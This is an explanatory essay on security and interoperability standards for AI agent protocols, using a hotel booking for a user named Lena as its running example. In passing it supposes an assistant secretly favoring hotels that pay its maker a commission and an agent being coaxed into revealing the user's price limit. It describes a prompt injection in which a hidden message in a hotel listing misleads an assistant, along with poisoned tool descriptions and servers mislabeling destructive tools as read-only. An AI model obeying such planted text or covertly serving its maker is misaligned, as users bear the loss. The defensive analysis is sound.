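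Cancellation stops a task, while revocation withdraws the permission behind it. Lena might revoke the agency's access because she no longer trusts the agency, whatever it is doing at the time.

OAuth has had a standard revocation message since 2013, but it goes to the login service that issued the token. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the login service, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If a token lasts an hour and a user revokes it at a random moment, it stays usable for another 30 minutes on average. With a five-minute token, the average is two and a half minutes, but an eight-hour job needs 96 tokens instead of 8.

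A service can instead check every token with the login service, which makes revocation almost immediate. But then no one can book while the login service is down, and each check reveals the token's use to the login service. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to notices of revoked access and changed risk through the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard. A service that gets a notice must stop using the old permission "without undue delay".

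Revocation can also come too early. If Lena withdraws every permission just after the hotel confirms, the agency can no longer cancel the room for her, so the hotel token in the example keeps the right to cancel longer than the right to book. Pamela Dingle raised the related problem in Vienna that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent that started it is no longer available. The temporary helper that compared prices may have stopped running before anyone sends it a revocation notice, so whoever issued its permissions needs a list of the permissions it passed on.

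### Finding out who got it wrong

Suppose Lena's card shows a charge of 240 euros. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket without a refund option. Without linked records, the user can't tell whether to blame their own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's.

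They propose four types of record, which share an identifier so that an auditor can put them together later. For Lena's booking they might contain the following:

| Type of record | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The program Lena uses | She asked for under €200 and approved an offer of €187 |
| Authorization transition | Her login service | Permission to pay €187 began at 10:00 |
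| Delegation | The agency's agent | It gave the hotel permission to reserve one room for €172 |
| Action | The hotel | It received a request and reserved a room for €225 |

The agency's fee of 15 euros brings the 225 euros to 240. The hotel's record is supposed to show the request as it arrived. If the request contained a price of 172 euros, the hotel overcharged. If it contained 225, either the agency's agent changed the price or its delegation record is false.

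Each company could invent or alter its records after a complaint. The proposal therefore calls for an independent store and, for important actions, a public log to which companies can only add. The log proves that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since, though not that it was true. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the companies collude, and that it works only after the fact.

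An auditor also needs someone to hold responsible. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out in Vienna that the keys WIMSE and OAuth provide belong to running programs and expire, but a dispute may arise months later. He asked whether the planned work would name a lasting owner for each agent. Thomas Hardjono said the American Bar Association was interested in how to assign legal liability.

The shared identifier that links these records creates a privacy risk. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Airlines have long known which flights people look at, but someone who could combine this agent's records would also learn why the person wanted the flight. Using a different identifier for each pair of companies, and letting only an auditor connect them, would reduce the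 risk. It would also make audits slower and more dependent on whoever keeps the list of matching identifiers.

### What is a standard and what is still a draft

| Requirement | What the other party can check | Finished standards | Still in draft in fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender holds the right key | Certificates for encrypted connections | WIMSE identifiers and credentials |
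| Limited delegation | The token's issuer, recipient, limits and expiry | OAuth and its token exchange | Transaction tokens; chaining between companies |
| Human approval | A login service issued a grant for these terms | OpenID's approval by phone notification | A method for questions in the middle of a task |
| Cancellation | The reply to the cancel message | None from the IETF; A2A covers one hop | Any method that covers several hops |
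| Revocation | The token's current status | OAuth revocation; Shared Signals | A compact list of revoked tokens |
| Audit records | Signatures, and whether separate records agree | General logging formats | Records that link approval, delegation and action |

The drafts are at different stages. The WIMSE group adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version as the group's working text. IDPro's *Assembly Required* describes the idea behind it, that agents have an "assembly gap" rather than a "standards gap", since most of the pieces exist but nobody has explained how to combine them. The table mostly supports this for identity and delegation, but hardly at all for cancellation.

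*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell 2026), whose co-authors include engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, is only an individual draft. It covers agents that act on their own behalf and leaves out cases like Lena's. The OAuth group discussed many other proposals at extra meetings in September, but Flanagan warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal there doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

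Auditing is at an earlier stage. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is also an individual draft, and so is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a competing log format aimed at the EU AI Act's logging duty. In May, Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed a working group that would define the records but no auditing policies, so it would not decide who has to keep them. The proposal got its first open session at the IETF's November meeting.

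### What no message can guarantee

Suppose the hotel's room description contains a hidden message to AI models that cheaper rooms nearby have bedbugs. The assistant treats this as true and picks a poor room for 187 euros. Lena trusts the recommendation and approves it. Every signature is valid, the price is under the limit, and the records are consistent, so none of the six requirements detects this prompt injection.

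A message can't prove that an agent has good aims either. An assistant that secretly favored hotels that pay its maker a commission could send exactly the same messages as an honest one. A declaration of loyalty in the message would be as untestable as the beliefs in FIPA's definitions. Hardware can produce a signed statement of which software was running, a method called attestation. That would show the hotel whether it was dealing with an unmodified copy of the assistant, but even the assistant's makers can't fully predict how that copy will behave. Kühlewind and Birkholz list model alignment among the problems their architecture doesn't solve.

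The messages can limit the damage. The misled assistant wastes at most 187 euros of Lena's money, because her payment service accepts only one booking under 200 euros. This works only if ordinary software around the model holds the tokens and applies the limits. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the model access to any credentials, since text that misleads a model can also get it to reveal information it has access to.

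A limit on money is easy to write. It is much harder to write one for an agent that negotiates, gives medical advice or edits software, because the same permitted action may be harmless or disastrous depending on its content.

### The end-to-end argument

Some engineers conclude that safety belongs in the agents and the applications around them, and that protocols should stay simple. They can cite *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1984 paper by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark of MIT.

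"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses sending a file from one computer to another as its main example. The file can be damaged when the first computer reads it from disk, when either computer copies it in memory, on the network, or when the second computer writes it to disk. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these risks. The solution is for the receiving computer to read the file back from its disk, compute a checksum and compare it with the original's. Once the two ends do this, they no longer need the network to be perfect. Checks inside the network may still save time by catching errors early, but they can't replace the check at the ends.

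A network at MIT checked every packet on every link, and programmers assumed that this made transfers safe. But one of the computers between the links had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes, after one link's check and before the next. The fault damaged the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printouts.

The travel agency's agent is in the same position as that faulty computer. Even if its connections to the assistant and the hotel are encrypted and authenticated, the agent itself can change a request for one room into a request for two. Only the ends can catch this, because the hotel knows what it has reserved and Lena's side knows what she wanted.

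In the chat at the Vienna meeting, Mark Nottingham asked why building context management into the protocol is better than handling it at the endpoints. The case for the endpoints is even stronger for safety than for context management, because what counts as harm varies so much between tasks. For example, a hotel booking needs a price limit, and an agent that reorders medicine needs a check for dangerous combinations. A protocol that tried to include every such rule would never be finished, and a company might treat following it as a substitute for its own checks.

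### Why the endpoints still need common rules

The end-to-end argument settles where a check should run, but it doesn't imply that every company should design its own. TCP resends lost packets from the endpoints, as Saltzer, Reed and Clark would recommend, and it is a standard because the two endpoints usually come from different makers.

The same is true of Lena's final check. Her assistant can compare what the hotel reserved with what she approved, but only if it receives a confirmation signed by the hotel in a format it understands. If the agency merely reports "booked", the assistant has to trust the agency. A stop button also works beyond the first hop only if the agency and the hotel recognize the message it sends. So the endpoints should decide when to ask for approval, when to stop and what to record, and a shared protocol should define how they communicate those decisions.

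Participants in Vienna argued over this boundary. The draft charter for agentproto, whose scope they rejected in a show of hands, excluded "AI agent behavioral security". Altanai Bisht objected to excluding it categorically. She didn't expect a protocol to solve deepfakes, but thought it should provide audit signals that help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, said the OAuth group should handle describing what an agent is authorized to do and communicating policy about its behavior. In March, *AI Protocols* (Jennings, 2026), a proposal he had supported, still listed "Human in the Loop" as part of the work.

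Bisht's objection seems right but limited. A working group can reasonably refuse to define good behavior and still define the evidence that others need to judge it. Leaving the subject to OAuth works well for permissions but poorly for a stop signal or a record of synthetic speech, because OAuth deals with access. Farrell's doubt about passing authorization information along a chain applies to both sides, though, because a signal that depends on that chain would be no more reliable than the authorization information.

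### Signals that depend on honesty

A common format doesn't help much if the sender can lie. Steven Bellovin made this point in RFC 3514, a joke published on April Fools' Day 2003. It assigns an unused bit in each Internet packet, known to engineers as the "evil bit", to security. Attackers must set the bit to 1, other senders must set it to 0, and firewalls must drop every packet with a 1. The bit is easy to include in a message and easy for a firewall to act on, but attackers wouldn't set it.

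Do Not Track was a serious attempt at something similar. From 2011, browsers could add a short signal to each request, telling a website that the user didn't want to be tracked. Users had no reason to lie, but they couldn't see whether a website complied, and hardly any law required it to. Advertisers and privacy groups spent years in a W3C group debating what "tracking" meant. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers said it no longer expressed a choice and ignored it. The signal still wasn't widely adopted when the group closed in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because websites could use it to help tell users apart.

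A successor, Global Privacy Control, is technically almost the same, but California requires many companies to treat it as a valid request not to sell a user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal. Enforcement gave companies a reason to honor the signal, and it would do the same for agent operators who could otherwise disregard a stop signal.

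MCP's tool annotations are closer to the evil bit. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach hints to each tool, including whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy data, and whether repeating a call has any further effect. A dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification's warning about untrusted tool descriptions covers these hints too. Personal Agent Protocol has a similar weakness, since each side declares for itself whether a person or an AI is speaking.

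The hints are still useful if a client trusts warnings more than assurances. A server's operator gains little by falsely labeling a tool destructive, so a client can safely act on that warning by asking the user for approval. It shouldn't skip that step because an unknown server labels a tool harmless. MCP's defaults are similarly cautious, since a client is supposed to assume that a tool without hints can change and destroy data. Marketplaces could also discourage false labels by removing any server whose "read-only" tool turns out to delete files.

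## How far the comparison with earlier standards holds

The evil bit and Do Not Track are useful warnings for agent protocols only if agents resemble firewalls and browsers in the ways that matter. The same goes for the lessons from Wi-Fi, USB and TCP/IP. People who apply them to agents rely on an argument with four steps:

1. Earlier standards followed recognizable patterns. For example, early weaknesses lasted for years, and companies kept customers locked in despite open specifications.
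2. Certain features of those standards caused the patterns.
3. Agent protocols have the same features.
4. Nothing new about agents changes the result, so the patterns will recur.

Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf, co-designer of TCP/IP, make the comparison briefly in the BLOG@CACM post *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* They name seven principles behind the Internet's success and conclude that AI needs an "IETF for AI".

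It is hard to tell which design principles caused TCP/IP to succeed. One proposed cause is its division into layers, but OSI had seven carefully defined layers and lost to TCP/IP. Another is that no company or government controlled TCP/IP, yet US agencies paid for much of its development and required it on their networks.

### The standards nobody remembers

Writers tend to choose famous cases, which are mostly great successes and scandals. Suppose engineers launch 800 protocols with working code, committees design another 200 on paper, and 5 percent of each group succeed. Then 40 successes began with code and 10 on paper. Someone who studied only the successes would find that four out of five began with code and might credit the method, although both methods had the same success rate.

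Publicized security failures are misleading in a similar way. Cryptographers examined WEP because so many people used it, and few researchers look for flaws in a protocol that nobody uses. Popular standards may therefore seem less secure than forgotten ones only because more people have checked them.

Including failures helps, but the lessons may still depend on which cases are chosen. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, drew lessons for AI from four cases, some of them failures: definitions of nanomaterials, an EU directive on environmental data, telecommunications and the Internet. The closest ancestors of today's agent protocols, KQML and FIPA's language, are easy to overlook because they largely remained research prototypes, as Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*.

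Two studies avoid this problem within the IETF. For *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, Huitema (2021) picked 20 of that year's 209 RFCs at random and asked their authors whether anyone used them. One was TLS 1.3, which had 21 listed implementations and ran in the major browsers. Another described how one program stored its keys, and the RFC's author knew of no other program that did the same. Huitema warns that 20 documents are too few to estimate a success rate.

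McQuistin, Karan and colleagues studied 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails for *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021). In a smaller set of RFCs that earlier researchers had rated, those that built on existing work and had well-defined requirements and uses tended to be more successful. That supports the people who wanted a narrow scope for DAWN and agentproto, though a correlation can't show that a narrower charter would make either group succeed.

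Both studies also found that the IETF is slow. The average RFC in Huitema's 2018 sample took three years and four months from first draft to publication. At that pace, a draft first posted in December 2026 would become an RFC around April 2030. But neither study can show whether the IETF does better than a company working alone, because both cover only published RFCs.

Lessons with a known mechanism suffer least from selection bias. For example, a fix that works only when both sides adopt it gives the first adopters little benefit, regardless of which cases were chosen for study. The claim that standards based on working code do better than those designed by committees deserves less confidence because it relies much more on counting the standards that succeeded.

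Agent protocols share the causes behind the better-supported lessons. They have network effects, and much of the harm from a weak server falls on people who don't run it. But agents differ from routers and connectors in at least four ways that could change the outcome.

### Software that changes within weeks

A router may stay in use for ten years, while a company may change its agent's model, prompts and tools several times a month. A flaw like WEP's should therefore disappear sooner from agents, at least from maintained products.

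Old hardware only partly explains why flaws in earlier standards lasted. Email sender checks and DNSSEC mostly required changes to software and settings, yet adoption of both is still incomplete because the people who had to make the changes gained too little from them. Similarly, an AI company can release a new model every month without updating an MCP server that its developer no longer maintains. Fast updates make early flaws less likely to last, but only where someone has both the ability and a reason to install them.

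Robots and vehicles are harder to keep up to date, so the lesson from earlier standards applies to them in full. Morabito and Tatipamula recall that firmware updates failed and certificates expired on many connected devices, the online services behind the devices changed, and owners abandoned them.

Rapid change makes another lesson stronger, because a certificate goes out of date sooner.

### A few companies that can force a change

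OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could push most public MCP servers to add a protection, much as browser makers pushed websites to adopt HTTPS. This weakens the lesson that nobody can make everyone switch at once. Their influence doesn't reach agents that companies run internally on models they host themselves.

These companies will mostly force changes that suit them. A company that can require approval before every payment can also drop the requirement if customers find it annoying. Their power also makes the contest between Google's and OpenAI's shopping protocols harder to settle. The lessons about lock-in therefore apply more strongly when a few companies hold this much power, even though that power makes flaws in the protocols easier to fix.

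### Adapters that a model can write

Earlier standards were valuable partly because connecting two incompatible products took weeks of programming. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) argues that AI agents make this work so cheap that companies can no longer keep customers by making their products incompatible. A model can read two data formats and write a small program that converts one into the other. If a service offers no interface for programs, an agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test that uses realistic websites, the best agent score rose from about 9 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in January 2026, compared with 78 percent for people.

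If today's agents had existed in 2013, when Google began replacing Google Talk with Hangouts, an agent could have passed messages between Hangouts and other chat services by reading and typing on the Hangouts page. Google would have had to block its own users' agents to stop this.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, measured how well agents cope without a common format. They built four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest console of a certain kind or completing a purchase. The agents reached the shops in four ways, and the results are averages over four models:

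| How the agent reached the shops | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Word fragments processed per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages made for people | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| MCP, with different functions and data formats in each shop | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb, which adds plain-language queries and a shared vocabulary to MCP | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |
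| A search index covering all four shops | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |

Agents that had to interpret four different formats were almost as accurate as those with a shared vocabulary, but they processed about twice as much text. Both groups used MCP to carry their messages, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without a common protocol. The web pages are a closer test, because agents could use them without any help from the shops. But accuracy was lower, and the cost was about five times that of NLWeb.

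Errors in adapters can be hard to notice. In *SAGAI-MID*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) gave six models ten conversion problems, such as turning one weather service's reports into another's format. Adapters that the models wrote as reusable code gave fully correct results 83 percent of the time on average, and 90 percent with the best model. The models nearly always found the right fields but sometimes filled them with wrong values. Success fell to about half on the two hardest problems, one of which involved converting units. If an adapter copies 18.5 degrees Celsius into a field for Fahrenheit, the field still contains a valid number, so a format check won't catch the mistake.

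*LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain* (2026) found a less dangerous kind of error. Two models preserved the meaning of engineering designs but made mistakes in the strict syntax of one of the languages. Such mistakes are likely to be noticed because the receiving program usually rejects a file with a syntax error.

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But if AI wrote all 500 connections in the opening example with 90 percent success, about 50 would be faulty, and someone would have to find them. This is one reason people who work with AI every day still find a shared format attractive. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a project that links 22 agents to more than 80 benchmarks through a common task format, which avoids at least 1,760 separate connections.

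An adapter also doesn't give anyone permission to connect. Many services prohibit automated access in their terms, and the web company Cloudflare leads suspected AI crawlers into decoy pages full of meaningless text. A model can translate an old assistant's memories only if the vendor allows them to be exported. Marro and Torr acknowledge that lock-in may move from the services to the agents that people use to reach them.

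With adapters written by AI, a shop could support both Google's and OpenAI's shopping protocols without much extra programming. Rival formats are therefore less likely to split a market than the history of earlier standards suggests. The adapters do less to weaken the lesson that a company can close its service to competitors.

### When two correct agents misunderstand each other

Suppose a bookkeeping assistant asks an accounting firm's agent to "clear" last year's invoices, meaning to mark them as paid. The firm's agent deletes them and reports the task as completed. Every message follows A2A, and both products could pass every conformance test.

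FIPA tried to prevent misunderstandings between agents with exact definitions. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), agents built on language models sometimes behave unpredictably, unlike such formal systems. Developers of older products also misread specifications, but an error usually stayed fixed once they corrected it, whereas two language-model agents can misunderstand each other in a new way in their next conversation.

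Agents may also understand each other and still act badly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that A2A lets agents represent people with competing interests but has no rules for bargaining. The paper warns that whatever habits the models happen to have will become standard practice. For example, if the hotel's agent persuaded Lena's assistant to reveal her 200-euro limit, neither agent would have broken the protocol.

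Agents can also interpret language, so an agent that receives an unfamiliar request can ask what the other side means, whereas an older program could only return an error. This probably leads to fewer failures that stop the work and more that nobody notices at first. It therefore weakens the lesson that interoperability tests make products reliable together, and strengthens the case for fixed fields wherever a mistake would do serious harm. If the accounting firm's agent had been required to send back "delete 212 invoices" for confirmation, the assistant's software could have stopped the deletion.

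### The case for protocols that agents write themselves

Agents could also agree on what "clear" means before they start. Supporters of negotiated protocols would go further and let agents write most of their own protocols.

No committee can foresee every task that people will give to agents, but the two agents handling a task can work out what information they need to exchange. They can agree on a format in minutes, write the code for it, and test it on examples. If their needs change, they can replace it the next day. Other agents can copy a format that works well, and a bad one affects only the few that chose it. Agents that can easily adopt new formats may avoid both the excess of options in OSI and the difficulty of replacing IPv4. People would then need to standardize only the way agents refer to their agreements.

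### The Agora experiment

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a system, called Agora. Its agents start by communicating in ordinary language. If they often exchange the same kind of message, they write a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format and what it means. Each agent's model can then write a routine, a program that handles these messages without calling the model. If the routine fails, the agents go back to ordinary language.

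Agora identifies each protocol document by its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. A message contains the hash, the content, and a list of places to download the document. No central registry is necessary, and an existing RFC can serve as a protocol document.

In a small demonstration, a tour company's agent asked a weather agent for forecasts. An exchange in ordinary language cost 2 cents on average, and negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost 4.3 cents. The agreement paid for itself by the third exchange.

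The larger experiment had 100 agents running on three models. Fifteen offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food, and the other 85 acted as assistants that sent them 1,000 requests in total. The requests cost $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language and $7.67 when they used Agora. The agents also formed chains that no one had fully planned. To deliver a meal, for example, a restaurant's agent contacted a delivery service, which checked with a traffic service, but none of them knew the whole chain.

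These are early results from a favorable setting. The researchers connected the agents by hand, and all the agents were working to complete the requests. They also compared Agora with ordinary language rather than with a protocol written by people, which would also avoid most of the model calls. The experiment shows that agents can agree on formats and save money by reusing them, but not that their formats are better than a good standard.

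### How Agora did in later tests

Du, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ProtocolBench*, compared Agora with three other protocols, using the same models and instructions for each:

| | A2A | IBM's ACP | Agent Network Protocol | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tasks completed, average score | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Average response time with 1,000 queued questions | 9.70 s | 9.66 s | 11.36 s | 13.14 s |
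| Share of the earlier answer rate kept after agents failed | 98.9% | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| Security protections present, out of five | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Agora was the slowest and lost the most when the researchers repeatedly shut down three of the eight agents. It did well on security, partly because the researchers had hardened its settings. Agora's main purpose is to let agents invent new formats, but the tasks were fixed in advance, so the agents had little reason to do so. The results are therefore a reason for concern about Agora's overhead, but they are weak evidence about whether letting agents invent formats is useful.

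Few other projects have taken up the idea. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) found that only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol let agents develop new formats while running. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) says that negotiating before every exchange would be far too expensive, so agents should save the results. It also says more research is needed on how to reward agents for sharing their agreements and settling on common ones. Agora's 100 agents did share their agreements, but a single team had set up all of the agents.

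### What agents can't settle between themselves

Two agents can safely negotiate how to describe a hotel room, but the rules for proving the hotel's identity have to exist before the conversation starts. If the agents negotiated those rules too, an impostor would agree only to a proof that it could fake.

Rules that protect a third party have the same problem. If the travel agency's agent and the hotel's agent could decide between themselves what counts as Lena's approval, they might accept the agency's word that she had approved. Both would save time, and Lena would bear the risk of a decision she took no part in.

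A matching hash proves that both sides have the same document, but not that the document is safe or that their models interpret it the same way. A protocol document is text from a stranger that a model reads and turns into code, so an attacker could hide instructions in it, as in a poisoned tool description. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that Agora's agents share these documents without any central authority. That makes sharing easy, but nobody is responsible for reviewing dangerous documents or withdrawing them.

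Adapters don't remove the need for common security rules either. Du, Su and colleagues point out that a program that translates between two protocols can't give the weaker one the protections of the stronger. If the hotel's system accepts any request with the right password, translating Lena's signed approval into the hotel's format won't make the system check it.

Samuele Marro, lead author of the Agora paper, seems to accept much of this. Marro and Torr call for signed documents that state what each agent may do and whether it may delegate, software that checks every action against them, and a way to halt or undo actions that break the rules. They also support open work on MCP and A2A, with adapters in case the field splits.

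Agents can work out many of the details that earlier committees had to write down, which strengthens the historical case for small standards. In Lena's booking, the agents could invent their own way to describe the view, the breakfast and the street noise. But her price limit, approval and cancellation would still need messages whose meaning people had fixed in advance.
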